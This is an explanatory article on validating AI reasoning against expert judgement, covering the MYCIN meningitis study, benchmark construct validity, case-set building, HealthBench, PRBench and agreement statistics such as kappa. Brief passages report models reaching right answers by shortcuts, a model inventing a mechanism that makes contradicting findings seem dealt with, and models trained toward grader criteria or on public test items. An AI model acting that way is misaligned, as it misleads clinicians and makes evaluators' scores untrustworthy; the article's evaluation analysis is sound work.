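# Validating AI reasoning against expert judgement: sampling, accuracy thresholds and timelines for high-stakes deployment

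## What does it mean to validate an AI's reasoning against experts?

Validating an AI system against expert judgement means comparing its answers, and sometimes the reasoning behind them, with those of qualified people on a set of cases, and deciding whether they match closely enough for a particular use. The practice matters most in medicine, finance and law, where mistakes can do serious harm and expert opinion is often the only standard for a correct answer. It is much older than large language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University used it to evaluate MYCIN, a rule-based program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism.

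### The MYCIN evaluation

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the best-known test of MYCIN, which used ten cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked deliberately hard and varied cases from a county hospital's records, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) then prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The drugs the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

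Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that a computer had written some of them. Each specialist marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, so each prescriber received 80 ratings. The full results appear in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited reprint by Yu, Fagan and colleagues.

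| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
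| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5%. But MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the result supports little more than the claim that it was about as good as Stanford's specialists on hard meningitis cases. Yu and colleagues called the small number of cases their main limitation. They stopped at ten because every rater had to work through 100 prescriptions.

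MYCIN never entered routine patient care. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders explain that most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, and that a consultation could take half an hour or more, much of it spent retyping laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Neither obstacle concerned the quality of the advice, and a comparison on written cases could not have revealed them. Active research on MYCIN ended in late 1978, and its knowledge went out of date as new antibiotics arrived.

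### The five parts of a validation

Every validation starts from a specific decision that the system will make or advise on. For MYCIN, the decision was which drugs to give before anyone had identified the organism. The program could also recommend further diagnostic tests, but the study did not evaluate that ability.

A validation study tests the system on cases that stand in for the patients, loans or contracts it will handle later. An expert-labelled case set is a collection of cases for which qualified people have recorded the right answer, the right reasoning or both. The reference standard is whatever counts as correct in the study, such as a panel's verdict, a later test result or an outcome.

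The comparison measures the system's answers against that standard, and usually against human performance as well. It also includes rules about what participants may know. In two earlier studies of MYCIN, on infections of the blood, the raters knew they were judging a computer. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in which the builders look back on all three studies, quotes one rater who objected that the program lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The meningitis study removed that bias by hiding the source of each prescription.

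Finally, the accuracy threshold is the level of performance, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before anyone relies on it. MYCIN's builders wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used it on patients. The two earlier studies produced approval of about 75%, which disappointed them. The meningitis study then evaluated human prescribers in the same way, and none won majority approval in more than seven cases out of ten. The builders concluded that 90% might have been unrealistic, because experts in the field disagree too often for anyone to reach it.

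### Three ways to make the comparison

The easiest design to run scores a model against fixed labels, with the right answers settled beforehand and a computer counting the matches. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* did this with 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing examination, on which four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Anyone can repeat such a test on a new model in an afternoon. But each question must have one right answer, and the score alone doesn't show how a practising doctor would have done.

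Having experts answer the same cases as the model gives a baseline for judging the model's score. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) gave 100 multiple-choice questions to five doctors and a range of models from 2024 and early 2025. The doctors averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The model's score would look much worse if we assumed that doctors would score 100%. But the baseline comes from only five doctors, and the team wrote the questions to defeat pattern matching, so the gap describes performance on that kind of question, not on medicine in general.

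In the remaining design, experts grade the model's output. This suits decisions with several acceptable answers, such as a treatment plan or a legal memo, where no answer key could list every good response in advance. It takes a lot of expert time, and the grade depends on who gives it: pairs of MYCIN's raters agreed, on average, on only 59% of the prescriptions. Studies can combine designs. Yu and colleagues had MYCIN and the doctors treat the same patients, then had outside experts grade them all. MYCIN scored 65%, which would have looked like a failure if the faculty's score of 55.5% had not been available for comparison.

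### Agreement with experts and being correct

*The Problem of Evaluation* distinguishes two possible reference standards: what eventually turns out to be the right answer, and what an expert says is right when given the same information as the program. The chapter describes how the two can conflict. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against four bacteria that might be causing an infection, and every expert on the case would have done the same. The laboratory then grows a fifth, rare bacterium that nobody expected. The program would score perfectly on agreement with the experts, even though it and they were wrong about what the patient had. A rival program that had somehow covered the fifth bacterium would have scored lower because it differed from the experts.

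MYCIN's builders chose agreement, and counted the system as correct if it matched the experts, even when both were mistaken. They did so because outcomes are a noisy guide to the quality of a decision: some patients die despite the best available treatment, and others recover on the wrong drug. Agreement tests whether a decision was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time, which is a fair standard for an adviser. But it cannot show that a system is better than the experts, and it counts any error they share as correct.

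The meningitis results also include the opposite case, in which an effective prescription failed to win majority approval. MYCIN prescribed penicillin for a patient with meningococcal meningitis, and the drug was effective against the organism. Four raters had chosen the same drug, but the other four marked penicillin alone as unacceptable because they wanted a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the bacterium. Across the whole table, ranking by approval gives a different order from ranking by coverage of treatable organisms. Faculty member 5 never missed a treatable organism but got 42.5% approval, lower than the 62.5% for faculty member 1, who missed one. Good prescribing also requires more than covering the organism, since a doctor can do that by giving every patient several powerful drugs.

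On 20 of the 100 questions used by Kim and colleagues, at least three of the five doctors chose an answer that the key marked as wrong. The keyed answer could not have won on any of those 20 if the reference standard had been the doctors' majority vote. The people who wrote the questions also wrote the key, so one group of experts was overruling another. Agreement among models is no substitute for either the key or the doctors' vote. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions, possibly because they had been trained on overlapping text.

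### Sensitivity and specificity

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a system makes, so medical researchers usually report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true problem cases that the system catches, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it correctly passes. For example, researchers developing a blood test for liver disease calculate both by comparing its results with a reference standard, in this case biopsies from the same patients.

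Suppose a model reads 100 patient messages to flag those that need a doctor the same day. Ten of the 100 messages do, according to the reference standard.

| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not urgent | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is 81 out of 90, or 90%. The model is right on 89 of the 100 messages, so its accuracy is 89%. A model that never flagged anything would have a slightly higher accuracy, 90%, but a sensitivity of zero.

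Improving one of the two numbers usually worsens the other, because a system can catch more problems simply by flagging more cases. Similarly, the county hospital doctors in the MYCIN study never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the harm of a missed infection compares with the harm of an unnecessary drug, which accuracy figures don't measure.

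### Benchmark scores and validations

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. A validation supports a narrower and more useful claim, for example that a particular model can suggest antibiotics for adults with suspected meningitis at a particular hospital, with a pharmacist checking each order. A high benchmark score is a reason to begin a validation, but it cannot replace one unless someone has shown that the score predicts performance in that setting.

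*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scores on a medical benchmark predict performance on real patient notes. The study matched each question in MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from US medical licensing questions, to ten patient notes from a large academic hospital that had the same diagnosis or drug as the answer. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the notes. Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, so the ranking of the two models reversed. A correct answer to an exam question was also a poor predictor of correct answers on the matching notes. When GPT-4 got a question right, it had a 29% chance of getting the matching notes right, barely above its overall rate.

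These models are long out of date, and the figures need some care because GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, and two patients with the same diagnosis may otherwise have little in common. But the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. Unlike exam questions, hospital notes are full of irrelevant detail and do not come with a list of options.

Few benchmarks come with this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes grading medical benchmarks on whether their developers show how scores relate to clinical performance. Full marks require at least preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical validation. Some benchmarks can no longer be used to rank models. The four models tested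 on the Japanese examination scored within two percentage points of each other, with no statistically significant difference between any pair.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

MYCIN's builders observed that some designers of programs like theirs did not mind how a program reached its advice, so long as the advice was appropriate. That position is sound only if there are enough test cases and they match future ones in kind and proportion. The share of right answers then predicts performance, whatever process produced them.

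The difficulty comes with cases that do not resemble the sample. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives the example of a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams, then misdiagnoses a confused elderly patient whose diagnosis depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing. No one could have predicted this from the student's earlier marks, because the shortcut and the proper reasoning had led to the same answer on every exam question.

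Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such shortcuts by altering 68 MedQA questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which leaves the medical problem unchanged but removes the familiar phrase. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 from 81% to 43%. No doctors answered the altered questions, so part of the drop may reflect an awkward format that would trouble people as well. Format is a less plausible explanation for errors on Kim and colleagues' questions. In one of them the patient has no brain, and GPT-4o still took an abnormal brain-wave recording as a sign of possible bleeding inside the skull.

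Newer models make fewer crude errors of this sort, but they can still reach a correct diagnosis through a poor process. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which covers 333 clinical tasks, Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right but passed only 29.4% of the tasks on the strictest measure. *MedEinst* (2026) examined cases in which one key finding should have changed the diagnosis. Some models never mentioned the finding, while more advanced ones such as GPT-5 tended to invent a mechanism that made it fit the wrong diagnosis. This is arguably worse than ignoring the finding, because the contradicting evidence would appear to a doctor to have been dealt with.

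Reasoning errors are much more common in some models than in others. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports them in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, with rates ranging from 1.7% for the best models, including Claude Opus 4.5, to 26.7% for the worst. None of the errors was serious enough to threaten direct harm to a patient. These rates are based on the reasoning the models wrote out, which may differ from the process that produced their answers.

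## How is a set of expert-labelled cases built?

All of these comparisons depend on a set of cases labelled by experts. Building one starts with choosing which decision to test and ends with holding some of the cases back, and a mistake at any stage can affect the final score without anyone noticing.

### Fixing the decision and finding cases

The builders first write down the decision the system will make, who will act on it, and what that person would know at the time. Otherwise, they can easily test something else. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *ER-Reason* that many medical benchmarks are presented as measuring clinical reasoning but score only recalled facts or the final diagnosis. Their test, built from emergency department records, separately scores how urgently a patient needs attention on arrival, how each new finding changes the likely diagnoses, the final diagnosis,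 and where the patient goes next. A model that diagnoses well but misjudges urgency could still score highly on a test of diagnosis alone.

Published cases are the easiest to collect, but a model may already have been trained on them, which is known as contamination. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, for example, publishes its case conferences with the diagnosis and the experts' discussion. A model trained on them can recall the answer, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new patient. *BRIDGE* (2025), which gathers 87 tasks from 59 sets of clinical text, checked for contamination and found that most of its tasks did not appear to be in the models' training data. Such checks are indirect because few developers disclose what they trained on. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reduced this risk by having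 clinicians write new scenarios about invented patients.

### Freezing the information

A case should contain only what the decision-maker knew at the time. Hospital records make this difficult because staff write many of the documents afterwards. A discharge summary usually names the final diagnosis, and someone may have added a line to an early note after a scan came back. If either ends up in a case about the first hour of a visit, the model can read the diagnosis instead of working it out. Leakage can also be subtle, as when an order for a drug that treats only one disease reveals the diagnosis.

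Setting a cut-off time for each case and checking every line against it keeps out later information. Mehandru and colleagues went further and released the evidence in stages, from the patient's arrival to the doctor's assessment and then admission. At each stage, physicians and models rated how much the new finding changed the likelihood of each possible diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

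Builders can also remove too much information from a case. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, Zheng, Li and colleagues had doctors either write new scenarios or turn anonymised real cases into short narratives, without unnecessary dates and personal details. This protects patients, but a doctor who rewrites a case already knows which facts turned out to matter, and will tend to keep those and drop the rest. The model then has less irrelevant information to sift through.

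### Choosing the experts and piloting the instructions

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance. Legal contributors needed a law degree, and finance contributors needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. The team checked résumés, gave candidates a qualifying assessment, and let contributors write only about topics they knew.

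Qualified experts from a single institution can share a bias. If a hospital's doctors all prefer the same antibiotic because their pharmacy stocks it, their labels will agree very well, but they will mark down a model that follows another hospital's equally good policy. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk in the MYCIN study by recruiting raters from outside Stanford. Practice also differs between countries. The criteria Ismail and colleagues used rely mainly on British and American guidance, while *ClinConsensus* reflects Chinese practice, so either set would need further checks before use in another health system.

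A pilot on a small batch of cases tests the instructions before the expensive labelling begins. In the *ClinConsensus* pilot, short lists of criteria missed central points and long ones spread the marks over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the team fixed the number at 30. Pilots also expose vague wording, such as "arranges appropriate follow-up", which one doctor may take to mean a call tomorrow and another an appointment next month. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to test one thing, to be either true or false, and to contain everything a grader needs to know. They also banned overlapping criteria, which would penalise a model twice for one mistake.

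### Labelling the cases

Experts should label each case without seeing one another's work. In *ER-Reason*, two emergency physicians did so, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Agreement would probably have been higher if the second physician had reviewed the first one's scores, since people tend to accept a reasonable judgement when they are shown one.

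The label can be a single answer for a simple question, but most professional decisions need a fuller record. In one invented case, a system renews repeat prescriptions. The decision is whether to renew without involving a doctor, and the cut-off is 9 a.m. on 14 May, when the request arrives.

> A 67-year-old woman asks for another 90 days of lisinopril, 20 mg a day, which she has taken for high blood pressure for six years. She feels well, and her blood pressure at home is 132/78. On 20 April a heart clinic started her on spironolactone, 25 mg a day. A blood test on 7 May showed a potassium level of 5.8 mmol/L (normal range 3.5 to 5.1), up from 4.6 in January. Nobody has commented on the new result.

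The patient's full record also contains a second potassium result, 6.2, from 15 May, and a note that the clinic then stopped the spironolactone. The builders leave out both entries because both came after the request and would give the answer away. The reference answer is to withhold the automatic renewal and send the request to a doctor that day. The experts also accept a reply that pauses lisinopril until the doctor has reviewed the result, since good doctors could differ about this. They then list what a reply should and should not contain.

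| Criterion | Type | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request to a doctor the same day | Required action | Critically important | +10 |
| Notes that potassium is high and has risen since January | Required reasoning | Critically important | +8 |
| Explains that both drugs can raise potassium | Required reasoning | Important | +7 |
| Asks for a repeat blood test | Required action | Important | +5 |
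| Renews the prescription for 90 days | Unacceptable action | Critically detrimental | −10 |
| Recommends a salt substitute that contains potassium | Unacceptable action | Critically detrimental | −9 |
| Tells the patient to stop both drugs, with no follow-up | Unacceptable action | Detrimental | −6 |

The severity labels and weights follow *PRBench*, whose experts chose one of six severity levels before giving a numerical weight. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights, which is 30 here. A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 18/30, or 0.60. If it also recommends the salt substitute, it scores 9/30, or 0.30.

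That reply could seriously harm the patient, yet it still adds to the model's average. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which any safety-critical error reduces the score for the whole case to zero. *ClinConsensus* weights all 30 criteria equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not capture how serious an error is.

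Zhao and colleagues also link every criterion that contains a medical claim to a passage in a dated version of its source. Reviewers can then see why a criterion is there and, if a guideline changes, find the labels that depend on it.

Another useful check is to have doctors who did not write the criteria answer the cases. Zheng and colleagues did this for 285 cases, with physicians from China's top tier of hospitals. On average, their answers met about 10 of the 30 criteria. This shows that a list of everything an expert would like to see includes far more than an ordinary good answer does. It does not mean that two-thirds of the doctors' advice was missing or wrong, because doctors write briefly and leave obvious things unsaid.

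### Keeping part of the set secret

Once cases are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Akyürek and colleagues published all 1,100 *PRBench* tasks used in their paper but kept a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on comparable private ones, it was probably trained on them. Zheng and colleagues published only 900 of their 2,500 cases and share the rest with researchers on request. All 900 come from the easiest tier, so scores on the public cases will be higher than scores on the full set. On the paper's main measure, models averaged 28.5% on the easiest tier and 18.0% on the hardest.

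Scale Labs, which runs the public *PRBench* rankings for the company Scale AI, features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. This should stop developers from practising on the test and resubmitting. It offers less protection against models being trained on the tasks, which have been on the open web since 2025.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how models handle conversations about health. Ismail and colleagues report that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. None are transcripts of real consultations. The conversations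 cover seven themes, including emergencies and global health, and involve both patients and professionals.

Physicians wrote criteria for each HealthBench conversation, with weights from −10 to +10. A smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, was checked most thoroughly and has 3,671 conversations and 34 criteria. The newsletter AiNews reports that a criterion counted for a conversation only if most of the several physicians consulted thought it belonged. Physicians also judged whether models' replies met these criteria, so that OpenAI could test its automated grader. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that exactly two physicians made the judgement in 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements were ties.

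The best model at launch scored 60% overall and 32% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 later scored 67.2% overall, 46.2% on Hard and 95.7% on Consensus. The same model can therefore score below 50% or above 95%, depending on which version of the test its developer quotes.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026, with 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply to a clinician. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from doctors looking for weaknesses in models and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

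In November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* gave scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional, and 41.2 and 32.0 on HealthBench Hard. Both models ran without extended reasoning, so the scores may understate their ability. The scores are also adjusted for length, because longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a reply loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and a shorter reply gains points at the same rate. The Hard scores cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's 46.2%, which was not adjusted for length.

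Developers can also train for this kind of test without seeing its cases. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a health model whose base version lost marks mostly by leaving out required points. After training that included examples built around similar criteria, its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 50.3 to 66.2. The score alone doesn't show whether its answers became more useful or it learned to mention more of what graders look for. A model shaped by one group's preferences also has an advantage on a test written by the same group, even if no case has leaked. For example, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose reviews of over 700,000 replies both inform how ChatGPT responds and become criteria for evaluating it.

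### PRBench

*PRBench* applies the same approach to law and finance. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals and asked them for questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would want answered. The questions cover 114 countries and territories and 47 US jurisdictions. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns, in which the expert builds up the problem by talking to a model.

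| | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 | 500 |
| Criteria | 10,264 | 9,092 |
| Median criteria per task | 16 | 17 |
| Best score in the 2025 paper, all tasks | 51% | 50% |
| Best score in the 2025 paper, hardest half | 39% | 37% |
| Best score in late 2026, all tasks | 59.5% | 61.2% |

The author of each task also wrote its criteria, and a second expert reviewed and edited them. Software then checked the wording against the project's rules. Finally, an independent expert judged 93.9% of the criteria to be justified. This is good evidence that few criteria are wrong or irrelevant, but much weaker evidence that another expert would have written the same list.

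One published task, for example, asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets, without forced sales, after a shock to government bond prices. A reply earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical early-warning triggers, the same as for correctly defining the liquidity ratio. Few treasurers would call the triggers unjustified, but many might have asked for only two or given them less weight. Models will lose some marks because of choices like these.

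The late-2026 scores for both fields are Muse Spark 1.3's, from October for finance and December for law. Scale Labs' *PRBench Legal* puts Claude Fable 5.1 third in law with 58.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1%, below the 49.0% of GPT-5, which is more than a year older. It would be surprising if the newer model knew less law. Its replies may be shorter, since Zhao and colleagues found on their medical cases that two models scored higher when asked for more detail. Without lawyers' scores on the same tasks, it is unclear whether 61% is above or below professional standard.

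### Real records and written cases

Alaa and colleagues' comparison of exam questions with hospital notes suggested that written cases can overstate a model's ability. Zhao and colleagues more recently tested ten models on both written and real cases. Their 852 written scenarios state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. The 365 real cases are about seven times as long. Each is a complete laboratory report with little context, and the model has to identify the problem without being told what it is.

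Eight of the ten models scored lower on the real cases. The exceptions were GLM-5.3, which scored about the same, and OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, which rose from seventh place to first. The two groups of cases also had different scoring criteria, so realism may not be the only cause of the drop. On the real reports, models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 17% for matching it to the right medical evidence. The second score is low partly because a reply had to name its source as well as state the rule.

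Real records can therefore test whether a system copes with clutter and recognises a problem that nobody has pointed out. Their weakness is that the reference standard can be wrong. *ER-Reason* scores urgency and final diagnosis against what the hospital's staff recorded, so if a nurse misjudged a patient's urgency, a model that judged it correctly is scored as wrong. Its records also all come from one academic medical centre and date from March 2022 to March 2024.

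Written cases let builders test rare and dangerous combinations, or change one fact and keep the rest. One scenario from Ismail and colleagues describes a woman pregnant with twins who has both severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Labetalol, a standard treatment for the blood pressure, can cause the airways to tighten. Three models from early 2026 scored between 7% and 12%. They ruled the drug out, but the scenario's author wanted them to weigh its benefits against the severity of the asthma. Some doctors would also avoid the drug in such a patient, so the label may partly explain the low scores.

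Writing a case makes sense when a hospital might wait years for a real one. But Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%, and they had just five. A developer can use the results to decide what to fix, but not to estimate how often a model would fail on an ordinary ward. That estimate requires real cases in the proportions in which they arrive.

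## What happens when the experts disagree?

Experts who label the same cases separately often disagree. In *ER-Reason*, the two emergency physicians disagreed on almost half of their scores. Anyone relying on the labels needs to know how large the disagreement is, what caused it, and which answer to treat as correct. Disagreement also makes "as good as an expert" hard to define.

### Cohen's kappa

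Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer, can be high for a trivial reason. If two doctors each mark 95% of patient messages as non-urgent, they will agree on about 90% of them even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the raw agreement. C is the agreement we would expect if each judge gave each answer the same number of times but assigned the answers to cases at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

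Suppose two doctors read the same 100 messages at a clinic where about half are urgent.

| | Doctor B: urgent | Doctor B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: urgent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Doctor A: not urgent | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 90 messages, so A is 0.90. By chance, both would say "urgent" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of messages and "not urgent" on another 25%, so C is 0.50. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

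At a second clinic, urgent messages are rare.

| | Doctor B: urgent | Doctor B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: urgent | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Doctor A: not urgent | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Raw agreement is again 90%. But C is now (0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93) = 0.87, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. Random answers would have produced 50 disagreements at the first clinic and only 13 at the second, where nearly every answer is "not urgent". The doctors disagreed ten times at each clinic, far fewer than 50 but not many fewer than 13.

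Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of readers who decided independently whether to recall women for further tests. At first screening appointments, the readers agreed on 89.8% of the women who turned out to have cancer and 93.6% of those who did not, but kappa was higher for the women with cancer (0.79) than for those without (0.59).

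One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which has the same formula as kappa except that its estimate of chance agreement stays low when one answer is rare. AC1 is 0.80 at the first clinic and 0.89 at the second. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn against applying the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" or "substantial", to AC1, because the two are not on the same scale.

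Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is inappropriate for screening, where few people have the disease. That seems slightly too strong, because a low kappa can reflect a real problem that raw agreement and AC1 hide. Among women without cancer, at least one reader wanted to recall 9,903, but both wanted to recall only 4,492 of these (45%). Among women with cancer, the equivalent share was 84%. The readers agreed very well about whom not to recall, but rather poorly about which healthy women looked suspicious. Researchers can avoid the argument over statistics by publishing the full two-by-two table.

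### How much do experts disagree?

Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, asked eight doctors to sort 30 invented patients into three levels of cardiovascular risk. Three senior cardiologists set the reference standard. Each doctor's agreement with that standard was measured by a weighted kappa, which penalises two-level errors more than one-level errors. The doctors' kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and pooling all 240 ratings gave 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.67). A study with only one of these doctors could have reported human performance as close to chance or close to perfect, depending on which doctor it recruited.

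Much of that spread is probably error rather than difference of opinion, because European guidelines set the risk level using a published formula, fixed cut-offs and a list of exceptions. For the 20 patients to whom the formula applied, the researchers ran it on values that eleven language models had extracted from the notes. The models' kappas rose from a range of 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90.

Other tasks have no formula to rely on. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) needed to know how many reasoning steps it takes to answer a question from a patient's record. Three specialists in internal medicine independently sorted 50 questions into four levels. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.487, and they disagreed mainly about whether a question needed two steps or three. Yet their majority vote matched a Claude model's labels on 47 of the 50 questions, for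 a kappa of 0.916. This is roughly what we would expect if each doctor made scattered errors that the other two usually outvoted.

In the largest of these comparisons, *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judge whether replies from 11 models met each criterion, which produced 82,500 pairs of yes-or-no decisions. Agreement between the groups averaged 0.77 on macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" decisions equal weight and is 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.71 for replies by Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for replies by DeepSeek V3.2, so measured disagreement depends on what the experts are judging as well as on who they are.

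### Why they disagree, and when more labels help

Some disagreements are slips, as when an expert misreads a number, clicks the wrong box or judges the same borderline case differently at different times. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies containing borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

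Having more experts label each case reduces errors from careless slips. If each expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right on about 90% and a majority of five on about 94%. Extra labels help much less with the other causes of disagreement, because the gain disappears if the experts all make the same mistake.

Missing information is one reason experts disagree. In the HealthBench data, physicians split on 22.5% of decisions overall. They split on 28.0% when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the facts were complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, so doctors can evidently agree that a question has no settled answer and mark a reply accordingly. If a message does not give the patient's age, asking more doctors will only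 produce more guesses, so the remedy is to add the age or to accept a reply that asks for it.

Vague instructions have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues found that their physician groups often disagreed over replies that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. The people who wrote the scoring rules have to decide whether an implied warning meets a criterion.

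Experts' professional opinions sometimes differ even when the facts and instructions are clear. This is why MYCIN's raters split evenly over penicillin, and judges on the same court dissent for similar reasons. Collecting more labels will show whether the profession is split 50–50 or 90–10, but it cannot make either side correct. Evaluators can accept both answers, or record the split and leave the case out of the main score.

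These causes are often hard to tell apart. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement in the HealthBench data, and most of the rest had no identifiable source. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their marks. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the remainder was due to slips. Showing each expert a few cases again some weeks later is an easy way to find out.

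### Turning several judgements into one label

A study usually needs a single answer for each case, which it gets through adjudication. The simplest method is a majority vote, but the result can depend heavily on who votes. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven specialists read 604 recordings of brain activity for signs of a prolonged seizure, which needs urgent treatment. When the answer was decided by two votes out of three, the number of positive recordings ranged from 4 to 18 depending on which three specialists voted, and the detector's measured sensitivity would change as well. Staff of Ceribell, which makes the detector, were among the authors, but the range comes entirely from the human votes. A majority vote also treats a 3–2 decision the same as a 5–0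 one.

Discussion panels let experts correct slips and point out facts that others missed. In the study by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, the cardiologists who set the reference standard first judged all 30 patients separately, then resolved their three disagreements by discussion. But a senior or confident member may sway the others. Agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence of how reliable the experts are individually, so a study should keep their first judgements as well as the final label.

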